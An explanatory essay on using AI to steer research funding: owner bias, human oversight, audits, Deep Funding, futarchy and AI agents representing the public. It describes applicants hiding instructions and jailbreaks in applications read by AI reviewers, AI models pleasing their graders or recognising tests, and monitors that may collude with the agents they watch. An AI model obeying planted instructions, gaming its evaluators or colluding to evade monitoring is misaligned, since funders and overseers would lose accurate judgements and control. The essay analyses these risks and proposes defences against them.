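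They would also test the people who review the AI's proposals, by mixing in deliberately flawed ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. American airports test security staff in a similar way, by showing fake weapons on their screens. If a fund's board approved 18 of 20 flawed proposals, its power to overrule the AI would offer very little protection.

### The owner's aims

The handful of companies that build the strongest AI models would gain from many of the decisions a steering AI might make, because they use enormous amounts of electricity, sell AI to laboratories and have a large stake in how governments regulate them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them richer still. A company that supplied the AI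 that advises the government on research could influence policy without lobbying.

An AI could favour its developer's interests by changing one score slightly. When the public fund gave health a weight of 0.4, income 0.5 and safety 0.1, desktop DNA synthesis narrowly beat battery storage, by 5.1 to 4.9. Suppose the AI came from a company that wanted cheaper power for its data centres, and it scored the effect of batteries on income at 9.5 instead of 9. Batteries would then total 5.15 and come first. Reasonable people could easily differ by half a point, so the board would have no reason to question the score. The bias might not even be deliberate, since employees who are optimistic about their own industry could easily train that optimism into the model.

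An American court has considered how much influence a supplier keeps over its model. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one.

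The Pentagon's reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk included the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves), according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no remote switch for turning Claude off. The court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that what matters legally is what a supplier does, not why. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

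The court did not find that Anthropic had secretly biased anything. The company had stated its limits openly, and a refusal is much easier to notice than a slightly biased ranking. But the point about new versions applies to any buyer. A research fund could keep using one version of a model so that its supplier couldn't quietly change it, but that version would soon fall behind newer ones. If the fund accepted updates, it would have to trust the supplier again each time.

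The ruling also shows that a government can put pressure on a supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association with an interest in the outcome, argues that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a tool for coercing contractors. A government with that power could also press the supplier of a steering AI to favour projects that helped ministers win elections, in which case the AI would serve the ministers rather than its owner or the public.

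The legal position could still change. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with the company, which made a real fear of sabotage seem unlikely. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

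A fund could check for an owner's influence by keeping a fixed set of old applications and having the AI rank them again after every update. A large change in the rankings that the supplier couldn't explain would be a warning sign. So would a steady flow of money to the supplier's customers, or a contract that stopped the fund from publishing its tests.

### Applicants' tricks

Applicants for funding have the simplest motive for manipulating an AI's choices. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned in September 2025 against using an AI to allocate funding. He predicted that "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they could (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. Buterin was responding to an experiment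 which suggested that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. He prefers competing models checked by a human jury.

The trick works because a language model receives its instructions and the document it is judging as one stream of text, and may follow an order in the document. The applicant can write the order in white letters on a white page so that a person checking the application won't see it.

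Researchers have already hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden instructions, reports them in research papers, theses and numerous CVs. Almost all of those in the CVs were instructions to recommend hiring the candidate, or something similar. The organisers of ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, found hidden instructions in papers they had originally accepted. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that the method can be highly effective, though it made no difference in a trial where the user had explicitly asked for a negative review.

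A trick that fools a model once may work on every application it reads, whereas applicants have to deceive a human panel one reader at a time. If a fund made 200 grants from 2,000 applications, 100 applicants using a trick that guaranteed a top score would win half the grants.

Hidden text is fairly easy to counter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every application to a standard form before the model reads it, and recording in the evaluation any attempt to insert instructions. A fund could also have the AI score both the original file and a copy containing only what a person can see, since a large gap between the scores would be a clear warning of hidden text.

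It is harder to stop applicants from practising on the same AI. An applicant with access to it could have another AI write 1,000 versions of a proposal and submit the one that scored highest. If the scores of equally good versions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 1,000 would score almost 10 points above the average, though the research would be no better and nothing in the proposal would be false or hidden. A superintelligence should be harder to fool, but applicants may have superintelligent help too. The signs of this are AI scores that keep rising while outside experts see no improvement, and many applications that use the same unusual phrases.

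### Losing the power to take the decision back

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without a badly aligned AI, a scheming company or a dishonest applicant. They argue that people keep institutions roughly serving their interests through both explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. They have implicit control because economies, governments and cultures can't function without human work and thought. Implicit control is easy to overlook because people have never had to live without it.

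In 1957, eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists publicly refused to help make, test or use nuclear weapons. Their refusal was only one of the reasons West Germany never built any, but the government would have found it hard to do so without people like them. If AI agents and robots could have done the work, the scientists could still have protested, but their refusal would have mattered much less.

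Competition between companies, and between countries, would push them to give up this protection. Students would then have less reason to spend years learning to judge research, so those skills might begin to disappear before AI had fully replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that losing influence in one area would weaken people's influence in other areas. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

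People could lose influence over technology policy without any single step looking dangerous. If a research ministry each year handed AI a tenth of the decisions people still made, people would make 35% of the ministry's decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. Cures might arrive faster throughout, so voters would see little reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

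*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, though that assumption has held up well so far. A more serious objection is that people can have political power without economic power. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians take great care not to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and no one has seen what happens to elections in a state that doesn't. Their argument is therefore a reasonable warning about a world where AI does nearly all the work, but weaker evidence about a country that lets an AI divide one research budget.

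The early signs would be mostly administrative. Officials might overrule the AI less often each year without examining its choices any more closely. The fund might struggle to find people who could serve on a panel, or need many months to prepare a grant round without the AI. It would also be worrying if the agency supervising the AI came to rely on it for most of the agency's reports.

### Human committees and the case for audits

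Supporters of AI steering can reply that human committees are biased too. Wennerås and Wold found that the reviewers of Swedish medical fellowships were biased against women and gave higher scores to applicants with ties to a committee member, even though that member took no part in scoring them. In the 1960s the American sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease, and the published article didn't disclose the payment.

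An AI's choices are also easier to test than a committee's. Suppose a fund suspects that its AI adds 2 points out of 100 to projects that use products from the AI's supplier. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the fund would need about 390 applications with those products and 390 without them to detect the difference reliably. Instead, it could take one application, change only the supplier's name, and have the AI score both versions separately. If the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, about ten pairs would be enough. The fund couldn't do this with a committee, because its members would remember the application.

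A fund could also ask rival models to judge the same applications. These checks would work much better against some kinds of bias than others.

| Source of bias | Rerunning a case with one detail changed | Comparing rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions from applicants | Works well, because removing them changes the score | Helps, unless the trick fools every model |
| The owner's interest in its own products | Works well if someone thinks to test for it | Works well |
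| The owner's interest in AI-friendly policy | Hard to test, because no single detail reveals it | Weak, because rival companies want the same policy |
| The AI's tendency to please its grader | Weak, because the AI may recognise a test | Weak if companies train their models in similar ways |
| Loss of the power to take the decision back | No help | Little help, because an AI would still be in charge |

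The reply is strongest for individual grants, where an auditor can change one detail and see whether the decision changes, and much weaker for broad research directions. Rerunning a decision shows whether the AI is consistent, but a biased AI may give the same biased answer every time. If it always ranked easily monitored AI systems below other kinds, an auditor would need an independent view of how much monitoring matters to know that anything was wrong.

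Rival models may not provide that independent view. If three models each had an 80% chance of detecting a bias, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would detect it 99% of the time. But if all of them shared a blind spot in 30% of cases, the chance would fall to 69%, and adding more models could not raise it above 70%. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the AI monitors inside companies may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

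Bias in a human committee also tends to do less damage, because different funders have different committees. If fifty funders with equal budgets each had their own panel, someone who corrupted one panel would influence a fiftieth of the money. If they all used the same AI, one successful trick or biased update could affect all of it. Human panels can share prejudices too, which would reduce this advantage.

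Auditors also need evidence that companies may want to keep secret. In the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A fund could bargain most effectively for its auditors' access before signing the contract, while it could still choose another supplier.

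## Ways to divide the work between AI and people

A fund can use AI's judgement without putting one AI in charge. Heidari and Mohseni propose deciding task by task which parts of research people can delegate. Deep Funding, a scheme for paying software developers, uses AI models to extend a few human judgements to thousands of projects. In futarchy, people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies. AI agents can also represent members of the public in a discussion about a budget. Programmers have tried Deep Funding on real projects and researchers have tested the agents with real people, but there is much less experience with task-by-task delegation and futarchy.

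### A test for each research task

Heidari and Mohseni's test requires human understanding and human direction. Under the first requirement, researchers may delegate a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without relying on the AI, and keeps the skills to do so in future. Under the second, the people affected by research and the institutions that represent them decide its goals and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

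They define understanding as being able to explain a claim, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and carry on the work without any particular AI. They expect people who rely too much on AI to lose the ability to challenge claims and to work without it before they lose the ability to explain claims.

If the public fund spent $50 million of its $100 million on the vaccine platform, it could apply the test like this.

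| Task | What the AI can do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which diseases to target | Estimate deaths and costs, and propose a list | The board chooses after hearing from the people affected |
| Designing vaccines | Propose and rank thousands of designs | A named scientist picks the ones to test and gives reasons |
| Laboratory work | Plan and run routine tests | Trainees do the work without AI until they are competent |
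| Checking the analysis | Nearly all of it | Scientists understand any correction that changes a result |
| Interpreting a trial | Suggest other readings | Scientists interpret it first, and a named author answers for the conclusion |

A drawback of the rule for trainees is that the AI would probably do their work faster. Heidari and Mohseni support the rule with an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which people learned to use a new set of programming tools. Those who had AI help understood the tools less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors, and they didn't save a significant amount of time.

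This arrangement would most obviously fail if people approved whatever the AI ranked first. Because nobody can see whether a scientist chose a design or just accepted it, Heidari and Mohseni rely on whether the scientist can defend the choice without the AI's help. The fund could question each team for an hour before releasing its second year of money. That would catch scientists who could give no reasons for their choice, but not those who had memorised the AI's reasons.

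### Verified and understood findings

An AI may produce correct results faster than people can understand them, so Heidari and Mohseni propose two labels. A finding is "verified" if somebody has confirmed it by a method the field accepts, such as independent replication or a computer-checked proof. It is "understood" if scientists can also explain, defend and contest it.

Mathematicians faced this distinction in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their computer checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued about whether it had proved the theorem or only shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could follow the program. An AI may produce a proof whose strategy no person understands.

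Suppose the fund's AI designs a new fatty shell for carrying a vaccine's genetic instructions into cells. Trials show it is safe and works, but nobody can explain why it causes so little inflammation. Doctors can use the vaccine straight away. The scientists label the finding "verified but not understood", and anyone whose later work relies on the shell has to disclose this. The fund then pays somebody to find the explanation. If its next six vaccines use the same shell, that research should get high priority, because a hidden flaw would affect all of them.

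The labels reveal a backlog of unexplained findings but can't prevent one. If the AI produces 100 verified findings in its first year and doubles its output every year, it will have produced 1,500 after four years. Scientists who can explain 50 a year will by then have explained 200, or 13%, down from 50% after the first year. Heidari and Mohseni leave each field to decide how large a gap it will accept. A fund could set a limit in advance and move money from discovery to explanation when the gap exceeds it, but this would slow discovery.

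Scientists would also be tempted to label a finding as understood before it is, because the label makes the finding look more complete. Reviewers can expose a false claim by asking questions, but this takes time from the experts needed to clear the backlog. And AI companies outside the scientific community can ignore the labels, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge.

### The urgent-need track

Using the unexplained vaccine shell needs no special permission, but letting an AI carry out and interpret all the research on a new vaccine would fail the first part of the test. In some emergencies, though, even the research may have to go ahead before people understand it. Heidari and Mohseni allow this through an urgent-need track, which requires exceptional stakes, democratic approval by the people affected or their representatives, disclosure, and priority for later study.

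In a fast-moving epidemic, a legislative committee could vote to suspend the understanding requirement for vaccine research on that virus, and the fund could announce it the same day. The AI would then design the vaccines, direct the laboratory work and interpret the results without waiting for scientists to understand each step. People would still decide how much risk of side effects to accept and who should get the first doses, but they would have to rely on the AI's interpretation of evidence that nobody else had fully examined.

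A vote could take too long in an epidemic. A legislature could avoid the delay by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as a certain number of deaths in a week.

It is harder to say which stakes are exceptional. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, more than most epidemics, but it does so every year. If malaria qualifies, so might cancer and heart disease, and much of medical research could move to the urgent track permanently. If it doesn't, understanding will take priority over people's lives merely because their disease is familiar. The four conditions also don't include an end date. A legislature could add one, so that the exception would lapse after six months unless legislators voted to renew it.

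### How Deep Funding works

Vitalik Buterin's Ethereum platform relies on thousands of free software projects, far more than a committee could assess. Buterin proposed that people be the steering wheel and AI the engine. People make a small number of careful judgements, and competing AI models extend them to everything else.

Jurors look at two projects at a time, choose the one more valuable to Ethereum and estimate how many times more valuable it is. Model builders then submit weights for all the projects, and the organisers score each model by how well it matches the jurors' judgements, including some the builders haven't seen. The winning weights determine how the money is divided.

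In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a newer version that uses a betting market. Traders, many of them running AI models, buy tokens that pay out according to the weight jurors later give a project. If a token sells for 3 cents and a trader expects the jurors to give the project 4% of the total, the trader can expect to make a cent by buying it. Buying raises the price, and the market's prices become the weights. In some of these markets, jurors check only a sample of projects. Traders don't know which ones, so they have to price all of them carefully.

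The organisers give an example in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, their update on a $350,000 round run with Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. A project with a weight of 0.1 receives $35,000. Jurors also estimate its originality, the share of its value that comes from its own work. If that is 80%, the project keeps $28,000, and the remaining $7,000 goes to the software it relies on. A third set of weights divides that sum, so a component with a weight of 0.3 would get $2,100. This way, money can reach a small but essential component that no donor has heard of.

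The public fund could do something similar with small grants. If it had 5,000 applications, experts could compare a few hundred pairs, and several AI models could compete to predict how the experts would have judged the rest.

### What happened in the trial

In the 2025 trial, expert judges made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects, and 30 models competed to match them. In a parallel market, traders bet more than $10,000 on the same judgements. Of the ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers also put in about $44,000 so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They count the $6,000 loss as the price of the information.

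It is unclear whether the trial paid anyone. The update says the winning model's predictions were used to divide funds among the projects, but it also calls the later $350,000 round the first to distribute money this way. That round was due to end at the same time as Gitcoin's next round, and the organisers don't appear to have published a final allocation.

The scheme depends on the jurors. In an early batch of 611 comparisons, two jurors who judged the same pair chose the same project 63% of the time when the projects were similar and 89% of the time when they were more diverse, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, so either could be wrong by about 12 percentage points. Disagreement about similar projects does fairly little harm, because when two projects are almost equally valuable, it hardly matters which one gets slightly more.

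Jurors' estimates of how much better one project is than another are a bigger problem. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg describes building a new app for the jurors. In a typical comparison in the trial, a juror called one project five times as valuable as the other. When Niemerg looked for the weights that best fitted all the judgements together, the typical ratio was only 1.8. If two projects shared $35,000, the better one would get about $29,200 at the first ratio and $22,500 at the second. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. Combined with the other judgements, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, but the app couldn't show the juror that.

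### How AI can end up judging itself

Niemerg's app shows jurors AI-written summaries of each project and an AI's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, which let them judge projects they barely knew. The app also uses AI to assign a weight to each piece of software that a project relies on, and the project's developers correct the weights they disagree with, typically four to seven of them. One developer gave more weight to two components because of planned work that the AI had no information about.

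The corrected weights then become the standard for scoring other AI models. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread where contestants explain their methods, Anas guessed that most jurors would change only a few of the weights the app had filled in, and built a model that started from those weights. Another contestant's program got 60% of its predictive power from the AI's ranking of the components. A model that judged the components independently, and better, could therefore lose to one that copied the AI's original weights.

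Contestants also found that they could do better by studying the scoring system instead of the projects. One, who posts as bobsloki, tried two ways of predicting originality. A model that used AI assessments of each project had an average error of 0.18. A method that inferred the jurors' answers from earlier scores on the public leaderboard had an error of 0.03, so a low error clearly didn't show that a contestant could judge projects well. The organisers can reduce this problem by scoring the final entries on judgements that contestants couldn't test against, as they planned to do in at least part of the contest.

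A market brings its own risk that projects could manipulate prices to keep more money. The organisers think that a project that tries to raise its own price only creates a profit for better-informed traders. For example, a project that pays a dollar for each token claiming it is fully original loses 20 cents a token if jurors settle on 80%. But if the price stayed at a dollar, the project with $35,000 would keep the $7,000 meant for its dependencies, and it would come out ahead unless it had to buy more than 35,000 tokens to hold the price there. Other traders could sell against it, but only if enough of them were paying attention, and at the time of the update they had placed just $1,500 of trades in total. As a safeguard, Gitcoin lets the evaluators' judgement replace the market's weights if prices swing wildly or somebody seems to be manipulating them.

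### The committee behind the jury

A committee of three decides which of the jurors' comparisons count. It accepts those with well-argued reasons and rejects the others. A new member needs the votes of two of the three. The organisers admit that the committee holds significant power and call it a stopgap. If two members preferred a certain kind of project, they could accept well-argued comparisons that favoured it and find fault with the rest. Every AI model would then learn their preference and apply it to thousands of projects. Gitcoin itself warns that small groups of evaluators encourage private lobbying.

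The organisers made other important choices too. The trial's winning model cut a list of 201 new projects to 80. The organisers then removed 27 more by hand, for reasons such as a lack of recent work, and added their own project to the list of those eligible for funding. They disclosed this, but a public fund could hardly let its staff add their own projects.

A larger jury would make the committee less powerful, but experts are hard to recruit. Although Buterin publicised Niemerg's app, only about 20 people finished the process, and most of the useful judgements came from people an organiser had contacted personally. Niemerg suggests funding a project only if someone connected with it serves as a juror. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would have a financial interest in the result.

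### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy in 2000, a system in which voters or their elected representatives decide what they want and how to measure it, and betting markets determine which policies would achieve it.

For the public fund, a legislature might define a national score out of 100 that combines health, income and safety. Traders could then buy a contract that pays a dollar for each point the country scores in 2036. Each proposal has two markets in this contract. For the vaccine platform, trades in one market count only if the fund pays for the platform, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. Once the fund decides, traders in the market that no longer applies get their money back. If the contract costs $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders on average expect the platform to raise the score by two points, so the fund pays for it.

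AI could make these markets work much better. Few people would spend a week studying a proposal to win $50, but an AI could study it for a few cents. If an AI read all the trial data and expected a score of 65 with the platform, it could buy at $62 and expect to make $3 a contract. Its purchases would raise the price, which would make the platform look better to the fund. Nobody would have to trust the AI's motives or understand its reasoning, because it would lose money if it was wrong.

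However, two market prices can differ even if the policy has no effect. Suppose battery storage makes no difference to the score, which will be 70 if the economy booms and 50 if it doesn't. If traders expect the fund to support batteries only in a boom, the contract will cost $70 in the market where the fund supports batteries and $50 in the market where it doesn't. The boom causes the whole difference, but batteries would appear to add 20 points. The fund could fix this by deciding a small share of cases by lottery and counting only the bets on those cases, but it would sometimes have to fund a proposal that looked bad or reject one that looked good.

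Long delays also discourage accurate trading. At 4% interest, $62 would grow to about $92 in ten years, so a trader would not tie it up for an expected profit of $3 unless the market also paid interest. A $500,000 grant would barely change a national score, so its effect would be too small to distinguish from the market's ordinary price changes. A single grant would have a clearer effect on narrower measures, such as the number of new vaccines approved, but these are proxies that people can exploit.

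It can be hard to measure what a project achieved, even in hindsight. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* discusses Optimism, an Ethereum-based network that pays for software after it has proved useful. In four rounds of funding, its evaluators struggled to measure benefits and to work out how much of them each project had caused. A futarchy would need such measurements to settle every bet.

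Traders who can influence events might also profit by making things worse. Somebody who bet that the vaccine platform would fail could spread false rumours about its safety. A superintelligent AI trader might also win money from the others until its own forecasts largely set the prices. Those forecasts might be excellent, but the fund would be relying on a single AI while appearing to rely on many traders.

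Experiments so far have tested only parts of the idea. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets where people bet on which software projects would end up in the top and bottom tenth of a funding round for Filecoin, a data storage network. People traded much more on the top projects than on the bottom ones, so these markets might be worse at spotting projects that a funder should stop supporting. Traders were also forecasting what a funding process would decide, as in Deep Funding's markets, rather than whether the projects would do any good. In its last set of rounds, Gitcoin came closer to Hanson's idea with a $125,000 round that explored markets whose bets depend on funding decisions.

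Running markets alongside another method would be more cautious. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* suggests letting traders bet on how much each project will receive, which would provide a second opinion and a fallback if the main process failed.

### Agents that speak for the public

Futarchy and Deep Funding both leave the choice of aim to people, but few people have time to take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a topic, then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. After each agent speaks, a separate AI revises a draft policy.

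The researchers began with simulated people. When agents wrote general rules, they always agreed at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. In each discussion, the agents divided a budget among four priorities. For privacy, these included limiting government surveillance and paying people for the use of their data.

To measure how well the agents did, Anthis and colleagues compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the group's final one. They added up the differences, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If somebody wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score would be 80.

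In a set of 6,000 discussions, the average match was 75.0, compared with 68.8 for budgets from groups in which the person had no agent. Having an agent therefore moved the budget only 6.2 points closer to what the person wanted. Each group had five members with different preferences, so even perfect agents could not have given everyone a match of 100.

An agent's influence depended a good deal on how people instructed it. In the same 6,000 discussions, going from 5 words a message to 100 raised it by about 3.4 points, going from the most cooperative setting to the least by about 3.1, and stating preferences in numbers by about 2.5. If these effects add up, they come to 9 points, more than the average benefit of having an agent at all. People who knew how to instruct an agent would have more say over the budget than people who didn't. Speaking last also helped, and in a separate experiment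 with models from five companies, the choice of model made a difference.

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans. Each tried three methods: joining the discussion in person, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

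The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each method. When people compared the three methods directly on a 10-point scale, agents closed only 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or 53%. On both measures, people clearly preferred an agent to the single AI, and preferred speaking for themselves to either.

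The experiment with real people measured how they felt about the process, but the figures on how closely budgets matched people's wishes come only from simulations. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". Each discussion included just one real person, with AI playing everyone else, so the experiment didn't compare using agents with holding a meeting of citizens. When the researchers asked about such a meeting, participants split evenly between sending an agent and talking to other humans.

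A research fund could use such agents to find out how much weight the public gives to health, income and safety. A thousand people could each spend a few minutes in an interview, and their agents could discuss every programme the fund was considering. The agents could also see confidential information, such as a company's unpublished vaccine data, but the people they represent couldn't check whether the agents had drawn sensible conclusions from it.

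Agents may also weaken one of the main benefits of discussion, changing people's minds. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 points when they took part in person and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but these people were answering a researcher's survey as they went through the process. Someone whose agent attended fifty discussions a year would probably not read most of the results.

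### Comparing the four

| | Level of delegation | Human attention needed | Protection of unusual ideas | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part test | Recommends on aims; decides unless overruled on routine tasks | High, and grows with the AI's output | Good if a person will defend the idea | Easy, because people keep their skills |
| Deep Funding | Decides the split unless evaluators overrule it | Moderate, but needs experts | Weak | Fairly easy between rounds |
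| Futarchy | AI traders largely decide the means | Low once people have defined the goal | Good in theory | Hard while bets are open |
| Agents for the public | Recommends, unless the budget is binding | Low | Weak | Easy if people can still speak for themselves |

Deep Funding saves the most expert time relative to its results. Its 98 projects form 4,753 pairs. At the organisers' estimate of 2 to 20 minutes a question, one juror would need between 160 and 1,600 hours to compare them all. An evaluator has to answer only 13 questions, which takes between 26 minutes and about four hours. The two-part test does not save time in this way, because people have to understand each important result, however many the AI produces.

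Deep Funding is also the most likely to neglect new ideas. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* kept moving weight towards a few well-known projects, and the score improved at every step, until Solidity had about 37% of the total. The organisers recommend the scheme for dividing money among established projects and suggest other methods for finding new ones. Yeung and colleagues would also require anyone who adds a project to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project didn't rank in the top 128. That discourages spam, but also nominations of projects that most jurors won't yet appreciate.

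An unusual idea could do much better under futarchy, since one trader who is sure everybody else is wrong can bet on it and shift the price. In 1903, a believer in powered flight could have made a fortune this way. But the believer needs money to bet, and the idea has to be proven before the bets are settled. Under the two-part test, an unusual idea needs only one scientist willing to take responsibility for it, but an AI's best ideas might be ones no scientist can yet defend.

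A fund can drop the two-part test or the agents at any time, as long as its staff and the public have stayed in practice. Deep Funding starts over with each round, though nobody can take back money already paid. Futarchy is harder to leave. If voters decide after three years that the national score gives too little weight to safety, they can change it for new bets, but traders have already staked money on the old one. Changing the score for those bets would cheat some of the traders, and keeping it would mean paying them according to a score that voters no longer agree with.

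The arrangements can also be combined, since they cover different parts of the job. Agents could collect the public's views before the board sets its weights, competing models could rank thousands of small grants, and markets could forecast results that arrive within a year or two. Scientists could apply the two-part test to the research itself. The danger is that the same AI ends up interviewing the public, advising the jurors, trading in the market and explaining the results. A fund that combined the arrangements would need to use different companies' models at different stages and have some jurors make their comparisons before seeing any AI's answer.
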